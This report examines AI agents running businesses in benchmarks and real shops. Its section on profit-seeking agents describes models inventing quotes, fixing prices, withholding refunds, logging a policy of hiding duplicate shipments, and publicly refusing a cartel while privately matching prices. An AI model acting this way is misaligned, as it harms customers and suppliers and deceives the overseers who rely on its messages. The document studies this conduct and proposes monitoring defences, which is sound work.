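| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.8M |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3M |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4M |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |

Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in the best of their three runs, and together they went bankrupt in four of their nine runs. The best run is a generous measure even for these models, because a firm that put an agent in charge of its money would get only one run.

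Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 avoided bankruptcy for all 500 days in every run, but each lost at least 63% of the starting cash. A firm that judged agents only by whether they avoided bankruptcy would still rate these three above Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending and waited in its best run, which ended with about $71,000.

Chen and colleagues' fixed rules are simple. They set three subscription prices ($12, $25 and $55) and never change them. They target one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. Another $200 a day goes on general development. Support spending rises with the number of customers, and computing capacity follows recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, all development and advertising spending stops.

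The comparison favours the rules in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules on the same random settings as the agents' runs and reported the best. They also gave the rules the most effective advertising channel, which the agents had to work out from sales data. A fairer test would choose the rules in one simulated market and try them in another. Still, the rules never respond to competitors or study the market, so an agent that can do both should have had a good chance of beating them. The rules' result is also well below the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues roughly estimate a company could reach.

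In an earlier version of the same test, three models beat the fixed rules. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reports $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. After the test was revised, the rules' score was the same, but Claude Fable 5's had fallen by 73% and GPT-5.5's had fallen to $33,000. No agent with a known score on the current version beats the rules, so quoting the older figures would mislead readers. No scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon appear to be public, so a newer model may have beaten the rules since.

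The software around the model also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the simple setup that Chen and colleagues wrote for the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. In both products, the agents acted less often per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the products' instructions, which were written for programming. A good score for the model alone may not carry over to a product, so a firm should test the whole product it plans to use.

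### What the stronger agents did differently

Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in all three runs. Random guessing would put a fifth of the advertising money into the best channel for each group. The two stronger Claude models put in more than that, and three weaker models put in less.

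Forecasting seems to have helped. Each week, Chen and colleagues asked the agents to predict their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than the three weaker models. The comparison covers only five models and doesn't show that better forecasts caused the better results. Qwen3.5-397B's 45 forecasts as a lender illustrate that an agent also has to check its assumptions and act on what it learns.

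In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days as the agent paid for advertising, development and computing capacity. If an alarmed owner had stopped it then, the company would have lost 37% of its money and missed the $12.6 million. But Grok 4.20 also spent heavily, without enough income, and none of its runs lasted more than 59 days. An owner therefore can't tell from the cash balance on day 30 which kind of agent is in charge. It is more useful to check whether new customers renew and whether the agent's forecasts have been right so far.

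### Recommending a budget and committing one

When an agent recommends a budget, the firm can reject it. If a manager notices that the recommendation is poor, the firm loses only the time spent reading it. An agent that commits funds can bind the firm to a supplier, a lender or a new employee before anyone has read its reasons. Because committing funds adds this risk even when the analysis is the same, a good forecasting record isn't enough to justify letting an agent commit money.

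An agent that can edit the budget can loosen a control on spending, even if it has no power to order or pay. The purchasing software rejects orders that exceed the budget. If the agent moves $8,000 from advertising to fittings in the budgeting software, it spends nothing, but the purchasing software will then accept another $8,000 of orders for fittings. Few firms seem to allow anything like this, judging by IBM's survey of finance chiefs.

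The agent also needs to count money that the firm has committed but not yet paid. Suppose that by August the firm has paid $38,000 from its $60,000 fittings budget, and suppliers are still working on orders worth $15,000. The ledger may show $22,000 left, but only $7,000 is free. An agent that reads the ledger but not the open orders could recommend moving $20,000 out of the budget, which is $13,000 more than the firm can spare.

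A useful recommendation should include the amount, where the money would come from, the most important assumption, the date of the figures, a deadline for replying and what will happen if nobody replies. Keeping a person in charge of commitments protects the firm only if that person answers in time. In the funding example, a manager who takes two months to approve the first request cuts the chance of success from 97% to 88%, the same drop as if the agent had been two months late.

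A firm can sometimes split a large commitment. The furniture maker could order 700 fittings a month at $8.40 instead of 5,600 at $8. It would give up the $2,240 saving, but if cupboard sales fell in June, it could stop ordering and keep most of the $44,800. Whether that flexibility is worth $2,240 depends on how likely the fall is, and a manager who knows the customers may judge that better than an agent that has seen only the accounts.

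## Running a small shop without a human manager

A shop combines the tasks described so far. When one agent buys the stock, sets the prices, keeps the records and watches the cash, a mistake in one task affects the others. If the agent doesn't record what it paid for a box of crisps, it can't tell whether it is selling them at a loss, and it may run out of cash for the next order. Agents' scores in simulated shops have risen quickly since early 2025, but there is still no good evidence that an agent can run a real shop at a profit without human help.

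### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The agent started with $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, which cost $2 a day to operate. It looked for wholesalers online, ordered by email and waited a few days for each delivery. It then had to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at the wholesale price.

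The suppliers were simulated. GPT-4o wrote their replies, using facts about real wholesalers. It also gave each product a normal level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Apart from the effects of weather, season, day of the week and choice of products, daily sales were roughly

normal sales × (1 + elasticity × percentage difference from the reference price)

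Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 a can and normally sells ten cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans, and profit rises from $10 to $10.20 a day. Raising it by 20% cuts sales by 30%, and profit falls to $9.80. The agent can't see the formula, so it has to find a good price by trying several and watching how sales change.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844, but a single attempt by a beginner is a weak benchmark. Sonnet was also erratic, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

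Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of an expected delivery, before the goods arrived later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier over a $272.50 order that had in fact arrived.

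Lack of memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its working memory had filled up, and in a separate test GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one. The agents kept acting on a false assumption about their stock. These models are long out of date, but agents in real shops have since made similar mistakes.

### Higher scores in Vending-Bench 2

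The second version also starts the agent with $500 but runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it adds suppliers that try to exploit the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five runs.

The newer version no longer counts unsold stock toward the score. This makes a big difference, because only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini in the first version ended with more than the original $500 in cash. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

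| Date | Leading model on Vending-Bench 2 | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

The best score doubled in about eight months, although newer models didn't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Models released since July may have beaten Claude Opus 5.

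The $11,182 is Claude Opus 5's score from running the business alone, though press accounts disagree about this. TechFeed, summarising an article from RuntimeWire, gives $11,181.87 as the average of five single-player runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents the figure as the result of a competition between agents. But in the competitive version that month, Claude Opus 5 came second with only about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

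Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $63,000 in the simulated year. This figure isn't a human result, though Epoch AI treats it as the performance of a skilled person. Claude Opus 5 reached about 18% of it.

Over 48 year-long runs of *MerchantBench*, another business simulation, the best agent configuration finished with 27.3% of the net assets that people achieved.

Simulated profits may also be too easy to earn. Chen and colleagues, who built CEO-Bench, object that simulated suppliers can reward unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might get a lower price by promising a wholesaler enormous future orders and then never place them. A real wholesaler would probably ask for a contract or raise the price when the orders didn't come. An agent that learned to bargain this way in a simulation could do badly with real suppliers.

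### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. People restocked the shop, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

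The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. People talked it into discounts, and it gave some items away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

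Claudius also failed to learn from corrections. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Similar problems appeared elsewhere. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

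In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with $1,000 of that same credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. The agent described the deal as raising capital, but store credit is a debt the shop must repay in goods. A bookkeeper would have recorded it as a liability, and the problem would have been visible on the balance sheet at once. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders from that sale.

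### What improved the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect a customer's money before ordering. A second agent took over T-shirts and other branded goods, and a third acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

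Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before promising them. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic also thinks the agent for branded goods helped, because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Better instructions reduced the unwise discounts, and employees were getting tired of asking for them.

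These explanations are Anthropic's judgement. The company changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Claudius also had to go through a person for every purchase. The results therefore support giving an agent good records and having people approve its spending, but they provide much less evidence about a shop that runs itself.

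### Why the AI chief executive helped so little

The supervising agent, called Seymour Cash, was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop money. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved nearly nine in ten. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite Cash, its chief executive. On some nights the two agents spent hours sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence", which used computing time without producing any sales.

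Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. For example, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius did not object, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

A supervisor is more useful when it has information or rules that the first agent lacks. For pricing, the checkout software can block any sale below the recorded cost, however persuasive the customer is, so the firm doesn't need a second language model.

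### Reporters try to break the shop

Anthropic's employees had been trying to trick Claudius for months, and the company wanted a test it didn't control, so it let Wall Street Journal reporters take over both versions of the setup in their newsroom. According to Futurism, one agent ran a vending kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 and another acted as chief executive. The shop ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

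Staff also gave the agents a forged board document. As with emails from a fake executive, the defence is to accept approvals only through a system that executives sign in to.

Reporters got the agent to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounts of the loss range from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. A single customer who discovers how to get free goods and tells the others can ruin a shop, even if most customers don't intend to.

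An Andon Labs agent called Vendo seemed to handle a forgery better in a trial that Fortune reported in June 2026. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to mislead it. One of them faked a letter on hotel letterhead saying that a request was officially approved, but Vendo refused the request. However, the staff had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have objected to the goods without recognising the forgery. A fake letter approving something harmless, such as 500 extra notebooks, would have been a better test of whether Vendo could recognise one.

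Vendo had more trouble with the routine work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. A firm could prevent the false records by having ordinary software mark an item as bought only after the supplier confirms the order.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubts people could do much better than the agent now running Anthropic's vending machine. That is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate that a good strategy in the simulator would earn more than five times the best model's score. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the claim, because in September it released Pion, a platform for handing a business over to agents.

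### A store in San Francisco

Andon Labs has since opened two larger businesses, with employees, rent and walk-in customers. The first, Andon Market, is a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card.

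By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 budget was left, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot. If the rent comes out of that budget, five months of it would explain $37,500 of the $40,000 drop. A human manager would have had to pay that rent too, and there is no human-run shop with the same lease and budget to compare Luna with. But the shop would have lost money even without rent, because its revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

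People still do much of the managing. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist. When looking at photos of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

Poor record-keeping by Luna, the shop's AI manager, cost the shop sales. Luna wrote a staff handbook in April that later disappeared from its memory, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). One employee kept arriving late, which left the store closed for hours. Luna took months to act, and fired the employee only after people at Andon Labs reminded it about the handbook. It then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

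The same employee had asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna approved the purchase and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. An agent can't enforce an instruction in a physical shop, so the firm needs a limit on the card or a person on site.

### A café in Stockholm

The second business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona has been in charge since mid-April 2026. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first. Two baristas make the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else, including hiring and ordering.

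Early sales looked promising, reaching more than $4,000 in the first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona sold 300 prepaid coffees to one customer for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes these deals, they made up nearly a third of it. The prepaid coffees brought in cash early, but the café still had to make them.

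The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that the café had less than $5,000 left in May from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, so the balance was a poor guide to the café's prospects.

The stock orders were more worrying. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers. Checking each order against a list of the café's equipment and recipes would have stopped the egg and tomato purchases.

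Financial Radars, citing the Associated Press, reports that Andon Labs' staff blamed the agent's limited working memory for its failure to remember past orders. Whatever the cause, the agent shouldn't have to remember them, because an ordinary stock record can show what is on the shelf and what is on its way.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the token costs matched or exceeded the revenue. Even at $8 each, ten purchases would bring in $80 a day, less than a third of the average daily revenue in the first two weeks. The novelty had probably worn off, and the café also had very little food.

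The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 reports in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) that Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because some went unsold and had to be thrown away. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. This eliminated the waste, but the café also lost customers who wanted lunch.

The formula for one-time orders shows why avoiding all waste is a mistake. Suppose a bun costs the café $1, sells for $4 and is worthless the next day. Each missed sale costs $3 and each leftover bun costs $1, so the café should buy enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. It would then have buns left over on about three days out of four. An agent told to avoid all waste would order none. A missed sale actually costs more than $3, because someone who leaves without a bun doesn't buy a coffee either.

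Sales records don't show customers who leave without buying anything, but the café's baristas saw them. Kenh14 reports that, according to one barista, office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. The café has a wall phone for speaking to Mona, but customers who used it to complain only heard the opening hours repeated.

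## Lying, collusion and broken agreements by profit-seeking agents

The agents in real shops lost money mostly because they kept poor records and made bad deals. A more capable agent can also fail by reaching its financial target through methods the firm would never have approved. In Andon Labs' simulations, agents have invented quotes, fixed prices with rivals and kept money they owed to customers, none of which a manager could have detected from the bank balance alone.

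### What a bank balance leaves out

Suppose the furniture maker tells a sales agent to finish the year with as much cash as possible. In December a customer returns a faulty table and asks for her $200 back. If she gets it, there is a 60% chance that she places another order next year, compared with 10% if she doesn't. An order would earn the firm $500 in profit, so the refund raises expected profit by 50% × $500, or $250. That exceeds the $200 refund, so the firm should pay even if it didn't owe her the money. But the profit from a new order would arrive after December, so an agent that maximizes only the year-end balance will keep the $200.

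A financial target that covers a longer period would help with lost customers, but not with every other problem. A supplier that discovers an invented quote may demand payment in advance from then on, but a lie that nobody discovers raises profit. A fine for price fixing may come years later or never. The firm therefore has to forbid lying and price fixing separately, because no financial target will rule them out.

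In the instructions published in *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of the simulation in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each agent is scored on its own balance. Customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine. According to TechFeed, the agents know their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. An agent can report a rival to the management, but according to TechRepublic, every report got the same automated reply and led to no action.

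These rules give agents a reason to agree on prices and then to break the agreement. Suppose two machines sell bottled water that costs them $1 a bottle. If both charge $3, each sells 20 bottles a day and makes a $40 profit. If one secretly cuts its price to $2.50, it sells 36 bottles and makes $54, while the other sells four and makes $8. The other then has to respond, and if both end up charging $1.50, each sells 25 bottles and makes $12.50. An agent that seeks only to increase its own balance therefore gains by proposing the $3 price and then undercutting it. Customers lose from the agreement, which is why price fixing is illegal in many countries.

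### Price fixing and unpaid refunds

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with its rivals and lied to them. According to Claude World, it persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and months later denied it. When the machine run by GPT-5.2 was short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, according to Radio Royal. Many firms would accept that price increase as hard bargaining, but few would accept the lie about the suppliers.

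Opus 4.6 also got a 40% discount from a supplier by falsely claiming that it bought from nobody else, then placed only one more order there. According to Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. It did this often enough that it credited "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars.

In a June test, Claude Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation. Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement because the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes both passages from the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. In five Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every price-fixing scheme. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did.

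Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations it uses internally. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the difference is likely but not certain. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. The number of emails doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

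### The July contest

In July 2026, Andon Labs matched Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed gives the final balances, and TechRepublic gives the conduct figures, totaled across all games.

| | Final balance | Truces broken | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
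| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 | – |

We can't tell from the 11 broken truces which model was the least reliable partner, because we don't know how many agreements each one made. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, so it probably had more agreements to break than its rivals did. Customers usually benefit when an agent breaks a price-fixing agreement, so a firm should worry more about its agent making one than breaking it.

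The refunds are better evidence of bad conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol paid an average of $109 in refunds per game, while Opus 5 paid $1.42. Matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 only about 1.5% of its final balance. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty.

Ignorance of the law doesn't explain the price fixing either. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it. It later proposed that the rivals divide up the products or set minimum prices, which is much the same as fixing prices.

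### Newer models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three models colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. These results, from September 2026, no longer fit Lukas Petersson's description of collusion as mainly a problem with Anthropic's models. Petersson, who is at Andon Labs, says in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that Claude models love price cartels and calls GPT-5.5 "basically clean".

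Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is sensible but probably misses some lies.

Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, but it lied about the prices it had paid. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut the agent's cost per soda by 26%. In another run, the agent multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

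GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The agent may reread such a note months later and repeat the behaviour without reconsidering it.

### Does an agent have to lie to make money?

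The soda example shows that a lie can pay in a single deal. Over a whole simulated year, though, the most profitable model was one that Andon Labs never saw lying. These are average balances from the single-player version, over five or six runs each:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
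| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented competing quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

The balances exclude the cost of running the models. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, and subtracting these costs narrows Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

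The table can't show how much lying adds to profit, because the models also differ in general ability. For example, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 competed in the Arena, GPT-5.5 won by charging lower prices. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. But when each ran a business alone, Opus 4.7 made 45% more. However, Andon Labs also found GPT-5.5 taking part in price cartels.

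Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but most of the reasons Andon Labs gives for the lower earnings are unrelated to honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept its price for Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped. According to a post reproduced on Backlist, Anthropic's report on the model also cites poor resistance to hostile agents as a cause.

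Invented quotes may have helped Opus 4.7 negotiate supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. Measuring their effect would require running the same model with and without permission to lie. Misconduct doesn't guarantee a good result, since Fable 5 engaged in it and still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

### What misconduct in a simulation shows

One objection is that the agents did what they were told. Radio Royal points out that Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it takes, and that bluffing at poker doesn't make a person dishonest in ordinary life. The instructions probably encouraged the misconduct, but they didn't make it unavoidable, since GPT-6 Astra faced the same task and never lied. A manager in a hurry could also easily tell an agent only to maximise profit.

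The models may also have inferred that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 often recognised the simulation too, and sometimes turned down a cartel because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. Such a model might treat real customers better, but it may not be able to tell real office work from a simulation, because real and simulated suppliers both appear as text in an inbox. An agent that mistakes real work for a test could cheat a real customer.

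Anthropic announced in July that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Arena results, because a model that rarely deceives across many situations can still do so often when it is competing for money. The comparison is also only with other Claude models, several of which also lied in Vending-Bench. A firm that plans to use an agent for purchasing should give more weight to the test that resembles purchasing.

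Andon Labs designs the simulation, runs it, judges the conduct and chooses which examples to publish, so independent replication would be valuable. Accounts of its real shops describe far more forgetfulness than planned deception, although the models there were mostly older. In its newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and compete for real profit, so misconduct can't be excused on the grounds that the customers don't exist. But the early businesses are tiny and provide little conduct to study. One had made four sales and lost $177.

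The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will lie in a real job, but they show that several leading models will lie for profit without anyone asking them to. That is enough reason for a firm to check its own agents for lying.

### What a firm can do

The easiest step is to tell the agent directly which methods the firm forbids, since a policy on the company's intranet has no effect if the agent never reads it. TechRepublic suggests putting the limits in the agent's operating instructions, including bans on making false claims to suppliers, coordinating prices with competitors and refusing valid refunds.

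There is little evidence on how well such bans work. The closest test seems to be the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which studies AI models that manage other AIs. TechRepublic reports that a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested, but gives no figure. Coercing a subordinate is also different from inventing a quote, and no published Arena contest appears to compare agents with and without a list of forbidden methods. In the negotiation experiments described earlier, some weaker models signed loss-making contracts despite instructions to reject them, so a firm shouldn't assume that an agent will obey.

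A firm can run a small version of the missing test itself. It could set up an inbox with invented suppliers, let the agent negotiate 20 purchases with the ban and 20 without it, and count the false claims in each set.

A firm can easily prevent some misconduct without relying on the agent to obey instructions. A purchasing agent has no reason to write to competitors, so the email system can block their addresses. The firm can also require the agent to attach a supporting document whenever it cites a competing quote. Software would then compare the price in the email with the price in the document and hold the email if they differ. This would have stopped Opus 5.5 from citing a $1.00 quote for soda, because the only supplier document showed $1.35.

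The firm should also measure conduct as well as profit. Useful figures include the share of valid refund requests that the agent pays within two weeks and the share of its price claims that match a document. It is better to make honest conduct a condition of using the agent at all than to combine conduct and profit into one score. If the score deducted $50 for each false quote, a lie that saved 35 cents a can on 1,000 cans would save $350 and still raise the score by $300.

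Somebody should also read a sample of the agent's outgoing messages, since a false quote or a price agreement would appear there. But messages can make an agent's conduct look better than it is. NeuronFeed describes how Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching a rival's price isn't necessarily illegal, but a firm that read only the email would not have known its agent was doing it. Whoever reads the messages therefore also needs to see the agent's notes and price changes. Grok 4.7's notes included its policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which a firm couldn't rely on supplier complaints to reveal, because suppliers wouldn't know about the extra boxes.

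## Deciding how much authority to give an agent

An agent's authority should depend on more than its skill. A clerk may be able to judge a $50,000 payment and still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this principle to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They first assess what an agent can do, which sets the highest authority it could hold. Then they choose a level at or below that, based on the harm the agent could do, whether people can undo its actions and who would be accountable for them. They expect most agents to work at the lower three of their five levels, where people make the decisions or supervise the work.

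The furniture maker has too few invoices to show how rare errors add up, so from here on the example is a larger imaginary distributor of building supplies. It receives 5,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each, or $10 million in total.

### Scoring each task

The distributor can choose a level for each task by answering five questions and giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
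|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody check the result against a record the agent didn't produce? | Yes, easily | Partly, or with some effort | No |
| Can the firm reverse it? | Yes, alone | With another party's help or at some cost | Usually not |
| How much money can one error move? | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
| How soon does an error show? | Within days | Within weeks | Months later, or never |
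| Do outsiders gain by deceiving the agent? | Hardly | They may win extra sales | They can take cash |

If the total is 0 to 3, the agent may act within limits. If it is 4 to 6, the agent may prepare work for approval, and if it is 7 or more, the agent may only make recommendations.

Reversal and deception need a stricter rule, because low scores on the other criteria don't make stolen money recoverable. If a task scores 2 on either of them, a person has to approve each action, whatever the total. If it scores 2 on both, the agent may only read and report. However low a task scores, an agent shouldn't work without routine review until it has earned that through a long record at the level below.

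| Task | Check | Reverse | Amount | Delay | Deception | Total | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense coding, under $1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Act within limits |
| Invoice matching | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Prepare for approval |
| Supplier bank changes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Read |
| Stock orders, about $6,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Prepare for approval |
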